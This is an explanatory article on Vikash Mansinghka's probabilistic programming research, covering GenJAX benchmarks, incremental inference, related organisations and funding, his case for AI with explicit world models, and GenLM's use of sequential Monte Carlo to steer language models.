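Random choices complicate the conversion. A GPU gets its random numbers from a generator that starts from a seed, and a naive conversion would give all 100,000 guesses the same seed and therefore the same random numbers. GenJAX avoids this by making the program parallel first and assigning the seeds afterwards. Becker and colleagues proved that the parallel program has the same meaning as many separate runs of the original.

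Their first benchmark inferred a coin's bias from 50 flips, using 2,000 guesses. GenJAX took 0.106 milliseconds, handwritten JAX took 0.105 and NumPyro, another probabilistic language based on JAX, took 0.151. In the curve-fitting benchmark, they compared six implementations. With 10,000 guesses, the slowest took about 8,000 times as long as the fastest. With 1,000 steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, where each step has to wait for the one before, the slowest took 26 times as long. GenJAX's speed was close to that of handwritten JAX in both cases, so users can write high-level programs and lose almost no speed.

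In a larger test, Becker and colleagues ran Conway's Game of Life backwards. In this game, each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Their target was the cover of Abelson and Sussman's textbook, drawn on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, and they looked for an earlier board that would lead to it. They divided the cells into groups so that all the cells in a group could change at the same time, much as Mansinghka's circuits had done with the black and white squares of a grid. After 500 passes, which took 2.8 seconds on a consumer GPU, the inferred board led to one that matched the target in about 93% of cells.

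In another test, a simulated robot worked out its position on a known map from noisy distance measurements. A standard sequential Monte Carlo method with 200 guesses took 51 milliseconds, and a version with added MCMC moves took 135. A custom method first checked a grid of nearby positions against the measurements and then guessed near the best one. It used five guesses, took 2.4 milliseconds and was more accurate than both. All three methods ran in parallel on the same system, so the gain came from the better guesses.

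Users of GenJAX still have to design such methods themselves and mark where the program should run in parallel. They also have to fix the maximum length of every loop, because array sizes in JAX must be set before the program runs. Church had no such limit, and a model that keeps creating new objects as it runs is hard to express in GenJAX.

### Stan and Pyro

Baudart, Burroni and colleagues (2020) divide probabilistic programming languages into two families. Statisticians and social scientists have widely adopted the first, which includes Stan. The second, which includes Church, Gen and Pyro, is more expressive and is popular in machine learning research. Stan restricts users to models whose steps are the same on every run, which lets it apply Hamiltonian Monte Carlo automatically.

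That trade-off works well for the line example. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can't redraw yes-or-no labels, but a Stan user can remove them by summing over the two possibilities for each point. That leaves only the intercept and slope to infer, which Stan handles easily. Programmable inference is more useful when the number of objects is unknown or the model includes a graphics program.

Pyro is closer to Gen and GenJAX. It is built on the neural network library PyTorch, runs on GPUs and also lets users customise inference. It differs from GenJAX mostly in convenience. Neither Pyro nor NumPyro has a built-in operation for choosing between two models at random, such as one for outliers and one for good points, so users have to imitate it with masks that hide the unwanted values. GenJAX has this operation, but accepts a narrower range of programs as the two branches.

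### Updating instead of recalculating

An MCMC program wastes much of its computation if it recalculates the probability of its whole guess after every small change. Venture and Gen already avoided some of this waste. Fabian Zaiser, at MIT, led work on a more general solution, which appeared at PLDI in June 2026.

The new compiler first turns a probabilistic program into an ordinary program that calculates the probability of a run. It then turns that program into one that stores intermediate results and updates only those that a change affects. Because the first stage removes all randomness, Zaiser and colleagues could prove each stage correct separately. They tested a prototype on 16 kinds of change across six models. The table gives typical times for three of them.

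| Change | New prototype | Full recalculation | Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel one of 1,000 points in a line fit | 0.017 ms | 3.06 ms | 0.010 ms |
| Move the line itself | 5.93 ms | 3.05 ms | 1.77 ms |
| Move a point to another cluster, with no fixed number of clusters | 0.183 ms | 6.64 ms | 5.14 ms |

With the new method, relabelling a point is about 176 times faster than recalculating everything, but Gen is faster still. Moving the line affects every point, so storing results only adds work. The new method is most useful for the kind of model in the last row, which CrossCat also uses to cluster rows of data. It is 28 times faster than Gen there, and its advantage grows with the amount of data.

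Gen was faster for 10 of the 16 changes at the sizes tested. However, Zaiser and colleagues ran it with an experimental feature that is off by default, and found that it sometimes crashed or silently calculated wrong probabilities. The prototype's design guards against such errors, but it does not yet support recursive programs, and it saves no time on long programs made of many quick, separate steps. Users still have to write the inference method and describe each change it makes.

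### Students, staff and collaborators

Several of the languages' main authors were Mansinghka's students. Cusumano-Towner went to Apple as a research scientist. Saad, who earned his master's degree and doctorate in the group and worked on Gen and its databases, became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon in 2022. Alexander Lew, a co-author of Gen, GenJAX and the PLDI paper, became an assistant professor at Yale in 2025. In his doctoral research, Lew led the development of an automatic check that a custom guessing method matches its model, since a mismatch is one of the easiest mistakes to make in programmable inference. Tan Zhi-Xuan, another former doctoral student and a maintainer of Gen, joined the National University of Singapore as an assistant professor in 2025.

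Huot was a staff research scientist until 2025, when he left for a start-up that the project does not name. Nishad Gothoskar, a former doctoral student, co-founded a start-up that is also unnamed. Becker was still at MIT when the GenJAX paper appeared in January 2026, and Gen's website lists him on the language's core team. The group produces a lot of software, and staff engineers have also been important to it. One of them, Alexey Radul, left for Google in 2017.

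Martin Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT, co-authored GenSQL, GenJAX and the PLDI paper, all of which include proofs that the software behaves as defined. Cameron Freer, a mathematician, also worked on GenSQL.

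## Present roles and the public case for AI with explicit world models

Mansinghka's work on Gen now extends beyond MIT to two non-profit organisations. MIT Quest for Intelligence, a programme that studies intelligence in people and machines, still lists him as a principal research scientist. According to MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Report to the President year ended June 30, 2025* (2025), he was on leave in mid-2025 and had given up his post as Director of Modeling and Inference. MIT Quest for Intelligence (2024) had listed him in that post a year earlier. His MIT biography mentions neither the leave nor a return from it.

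### CHI FRO and its money

Convergent Research's biography of Mansinghka lists him as "Co-Founder and Board Member" without naming the organisation. Marblestone and Gamick (2025) write that they founded Convergent itself in 2021, so the role is probably at CHI FRO, a non-profit that Convergent helped to start. Convergent sets up focused research organisations (FROs), non-profit start-ups that each try to remove one bottleneck in science.

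CHI FRO started in 2023 and develops Gen. Its larger aim is to build standard computer models of the human mind that explain how the brain works, with eventual uses in mental health, education and economics. By mid-2025 it had finished the first stage of a collaboration with the Quest, including the open-source release of GenJAX. The second stage was to include tests of a theory of how spiking neurons could carry out probabilistic inference.

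CHI FRO seems to have moved out of Convergent since then. Convergent Research's *CHI-FRO* describes it as "initially incubated under Convergent Research and more recently through the Probabilistic Computing Foundation", although CHI FRO still calls itself a Convergent organisation on its website.

The foundation dates from 2017. Cause IQ's *Probalistic Computing Foundation* (the misspelling recurs in other copies of its tax records) lists assets of $24.9 million at the end of 2024 and spending of about $503,000 that year. Granted AI's *Probabilistic Computing Foundation Inc* lists $24.5 million in grants from a single funder, evidently the Aphorism Foundation, which had also supported the early work on Gen. Cause IQ lists Mansinghka as the unpaid president. But Lucido's *Probalistic Computing Foundation Inc* shows two presidents in the 2024 filing, one of whom served for only part of the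 year, so someone else may hold the post now.

There is also commercial activity around the group. The Quest reported the founding of "GenWeb and other for-profit startups" without naming the founders. Besides Gothoskar and Huot, the MIT Probabilistic Computing Project lists three former members at a "stealth startup", one that keeps its business private. LeBrun, a former CHI FRO engineer, leads research engineering at a stealth startup that combines probabilistic programming with language models, which may or may not be the same company. None of these sources connects Mansinghka with this commercial activity.

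### Golf carts and zebrafish

Mansinghka made his fullest public case for a different kind of AI in August 2024, in a lecture to a summer course on brains, minds and machines. He criticized end-to-end learning, which trains one neural network to go directly from raw input to output without specifying what it represents internally. Mansinghka (2024) acknowledged in *Embodied Cognition* that this approach has produced "incredibly impressive advances". But it needs internet-scale data, expensive simulations and often a steady supply of human feedback. His objections concerned cost and reliability, and he took no position in the lecture on regulation or catastrophic risks from AI.

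He began with a video in which a Tesla's display kept changing its interpretation of a horse-drawn buggy in front of the car. He said a person whose perceptions fluctuated like that would seem delirious. He then cited two companies that had closed, the driverless trucking firm Starsky Robotics and the car developer Argo AI. Starsky's account of its failure included a curve in which performance improves with more data and then levels off at a point that nobody can predict. A company therefore has to spend the money before it learns whether that level is high enough to be safe.

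Children and orangutans, by contrast, can steer a golf cart with little practice. Mansinghka concluded that driverless cars had failed at perception, and that deciding what to do with a correct picture of the road was the smaller problem. The video supports this, but the two companies' records show only that progress was slow and hard to forecast, not whether the mistakes were in perception or decision-making.

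A student objected that people had designed golf carts and their surroundings to suit primates. Mansinghka replied that even zebrafish larvae hunt tiny prey in three dimensions, and that their behaviour shows they use a 3D map. Animals without a good enough model of their surroundings would starve. He wants AI systems to have a similar world model, an internal representation of their surroundings that explicitly includes objects, surfaces and uncertainties.

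The zebrafish is a good answer to the student, but a defender of large-scale learning can still object. A larva hatches with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the defender can count that as training and the fish's first hunt as the use of a trained system. On this view, the fish shows that built-in structure reduces the experience an animal needs, but not that engineers can write such structure themselves.

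### A robot in the wrong room

Mansinghka's clearest illustration was a simulated robot. The programmers put it in one room and told it it was in another. When it drove out the door, its sensor readings no longer matched the map.

Bayes' rule shows how a program can recover from this. Suppose it starts out 99% sure of the stated room. It then receives a reading that has a probability of 0.001 in that room and 0.5 in the other one:

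P(stated room | reading) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

A single surprising reading reduces the program's belief in the stated room from 99% to 17%.

In the demonstration, however, the program first concluded that its sensors were unreliable, and only later that it was in the wrong room. Its world model covered the sensors as well as the building, and the program estimated how often a reading was wrong and how much noise to expect in the others. It could therefore consider a third explanation, that it was in the stated room with faulty sensors. Extending the example slightly shows why this explanation came first. Suppose the initial 99% is divided into 94% for the stated room with good sensors and 5% for the stated room with faulty ones. Faulty sensors can produce almost any reading, so suppose each odd reading has a probability of 0.2 under that explanation.

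| Explanation | At the start | After 1 reading | After 2 readings | After 5 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated room, good sensors | 94% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Stated room, faulty sensors | 5% | 63% | 44% | 5% |
| Other room, good sensors | 1% | 31% | 56% | 95% |

At first, faulty sensors are five times as probable as a wrong room, so they are the best explanation of one odd reading. But the readings are more probable if the room is wrong, so each one multiplies the odds of a wrong room against faulty sensors by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and after two readings a wrong room is the more probable explanation.

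Roboticists call this the kidnapped robot problem, and earlier probabilistic methods could already recover from versions of it. Mansinghka adds joint reasoning about the map and the sensors. He also said neural networks for finding a robot's position can struggle in this situation, but he gave no measurements.

### Seeing a clamp on a coffee can

His group's system 3DP3 applies the same kind of reasoning to images. It takes a colour picture along with a measurement of the depth at each pixel, and works out which objects are present, where they are and which of them touch. The generative model, written in Gen, has four steps:

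1. It chooses shapes for the objects, built from small cubes.
2. It arranges the objects in a scene, either floating or resting flat against one another.
3. It calculates the depth image that a camera would record from a given viewpoint.
4. It adds noise, because real depth cameras are surprisingly erratic.

Inference then searches for scenes that could have produced the camera's image. 3DP3 learns the shape of a new object from a few pictures. If those pictures show only the outside of a cup, it represents the inside as unknown.

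Mansinghka compared 3DP3 with DenseFusion, a popular neural network, on a standard collection of videos of objects on tables. By his account, 3DP3 set an accuracy record for estimating the objects' positions and orientations when his group published it. It also made fewer of the large errors that could cause a robot to fail completely. DenseFusion was faster, at about four images a second.

3DP3 made an informative mistake in a scene where a clamp leans at an angle on a coffee can. Its model allows only floating objects and flat contact, so it put the clamp in the right place but recorded it as floating. Mansinghka regards this as a strength, since the system still detects an object whose position it can't explain. This is a strength for a robot that only needs to avoid the clamp, but a robot that picked up the can would have no basis for predicting that the clamp would fall.

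He also showed a newer neural system, NVIDIA's FoundationPose, which had trained on synthetic images for roughly 600 hours on a powerful GPU. In one video, it lost track of a car that turned and passed behind a bicycle. A system from Mansinghka's group, which had not been trained on outdoor scenes, followed the car and a second object through the same video. This is only one video, and Mansinghka chose it to make his point.

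The group has since built a prototype called Gen3D, which learns new objects in real time on one GPU. The Quest reported that it outperforms video networks that had trained for more than 500 GPU-hours. This is some of the best evidence for Mansinghka's approach, but training hours are a poor measure of efficiency. A company can train a network once and copy it into many robots, while Gen3D has to repeat its inference for every new image in every robot. A fair comparison would count all the computing each system uses over its lifetime.

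### The bitter lesson

Driverless cars have provided stronger evidence for learned perception than the lecture implied. Waymo was already carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix and San Francisco when Mansinghka spoke, and it has since expanded to other cities. Its cars depend heavily on neural networks, but they also use laser sensors and detailed maps, and their software tracks explicit objects such as pedestrians, so they don't test pure end-to-end learning. Waymo's success makes it hard to maintain that learned perception can't support a driverless car. It doesn't refute Mansinghka's point about the cost of data, because it took many millions of miles of driving.

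The general argument against his approach is known as the bitter lesson, after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into AI systems, and that general methods using more computing power keep outperforming those systems. Mansinghka answered that built-in knowledge does harm when it is false. He considers it safe to assume that the world contains objects and that light bouncing off them produces images. In his view, the rest of the model should assume as little as possible, so that the system can still detect a floating clamp or an object that teleports.

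This addresses the danger of false assumptions, but not the labour of turning the laws of optics into approximations that run quickly and tolerate messy data. Mansinghka told the students that designing the model of sensor noise "is not easy", and that better noise models were one of his field's main advances of the previous decade. He compared the work to early video game graphics, where programmers looked for shortcuts that were fast and looked good. Two of his own students were still debating how much of the physics of lighting to include. Sutton's objection applies to this kind of work, because faster computers don't by themselves produce better hand-made approximations.

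Large language models may reduce the labour of writing probabilistic models. Tenenbaum (2026) predicts in *Language Is Not All You Need* that researchers using AI coding tools will soon write in a day models that used to take weeks. If so, Mansinghka's approach would benefit from scaling, even though he presents it as an alternative to scaling. Tenenbaum, who thanks Mansinghka for contributions to the research in the essay, is sceptical that scaling is the best route to human-like intelligence. But he calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars" and admits that the alternative is not nearly as far along.

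### Steering language models

The group also uses probabilistic inference to control language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The simplest way to make it obey a rule is to block any token that would break the rule. This can lead it into a trap. Suppose that it starts a sentence with word A 90% of the time and word B 10% of the time. After A, only 1% of its usual continuations satisfy the rule, while after B, 90% do. Blocking leaves the first choice unchanged, so 90% of the sentences still start with A and then have to continue in a way that the model finds very unnatural. But among the sentences that the model would have written anyway and that satisfy the rule, A's share is

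(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

So B should come first about 91% of the time.

Sequential Monte Carlo can correct this. The program starts 100 drafts, of which about 90 begin with A and 10 with B. At the next token, it multiplies each draft's weight by the share of continuations that the rule allows. The A drafts then have a total weight of 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 and the B drafts 10 × 0.9 = 9. The program then copies drafts in proportion to their weights, so about 91 of the new 100 begin with B.

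GenLM is the group's software for this kind of control. The Quest reported that GenLM let small open-source models outperform models more than eight times their size at writing code, translating sentences into formal commands and turning questions into database queries. These tasks suit the method because a computer can check much of the output as the model writes it.

Writing the control program still takes an expert. DisCIPL instead uses a language model to read the task and write an inference program that directs several smaller models. Jacob Andreas, who studies language models at MIT, developed it with Tenenbaum, Mansinghka and others. MIT Quest for Intelligence (2026) presents it as a response to the cost, delay and energy use of running complex reasoning tasks through large models. MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department gives itinerary planning and budgeting as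 examples of DisCIPL's tasks.

For a trip with a spending limit, such a program could add up the cost after every booking, drop the drafts that exceed the limit and copy the promising ones. Whether a ten-year-old will enjoy a museum is harder to check. The program would have to ask a language model, and the answer would depend on that model's judgment. The model in charge can also write a faulty check, which the smaller models will then follow.

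### An alternative route to general AI?

Mansinghka and Tenenbaum lead the Quest's Scaling Inference work. The Quest says the goal is AI that matches or exceeds the speed, robustness and flexibility of human intelligence with 100 to 1,000 times less computation than deep learning. The Quest has not reported reaching that goal.

The boldest version of this case appears in *ProbComp*, a page from Japan's National Institute of Informatics. It calls probabilistic programming "an alternative shot-on-goal for AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and potentially far more valuable than today's deep learning. The page is unsigned. Its opening closely matches the Quest's description of Scaling Inference, so the text probably came from the MIT group, but nothing shows that Mansinghka wrote it. Its slogan, "scaling AI the human way", goes back at least to a 2018 talk by Tenenbaum, recorded on the Center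 for Brains, Minds and Machines' *MIT Quest Launch* page.

The page's claim about program length is easier to believe than its claim about power efficiency. According to the page, programs in the group's languages are about a twentieth the length of expert handwritten code, which fits the short programs the group has published. The page's estimate for stochastic hardware is that it could be 100 to 10,000 times more power-efficient. The group's earlier chip designs were far faster than ordinary processors on particular tasks, but those speed gains don't establish power efficiency.

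The page also suggests that AI could learn in real time on "just tens of watts". One demonstration in the 2024 lecture came fairly close to this, acquiring and tracking new objects at about ten images a second on an NVIDIA L4, a small GPU that draws at most about 72 watts. But tracking a few objects is a much narrower task than general intelligence, which also needs language, planning and knowledge of other people.

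The case for auditability is stronger. Gen records every random choice in a program by name, so an engineer can look up why the lost robot stopped relying on its sensors. The hidden values in a neural network don't have such labels. In another demonstration, the system modeled only a room's floor and ceiling. When someone rolled in a chair, it marked the chair's pixels in yellow as data it could not explain.

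Still, a readable record doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the robot were in a third room that its model left out, and the readings there resembled those from the second, the calculation above would still give the second room a 95% probability. An engineer could see exactly how the calculation produced that number, but would have to notice independently that a room was missing. Where a language model supplies part of the reasoning, as in GenLM, the record can show which words it proposed and how probable they were, but not why it proposed them.
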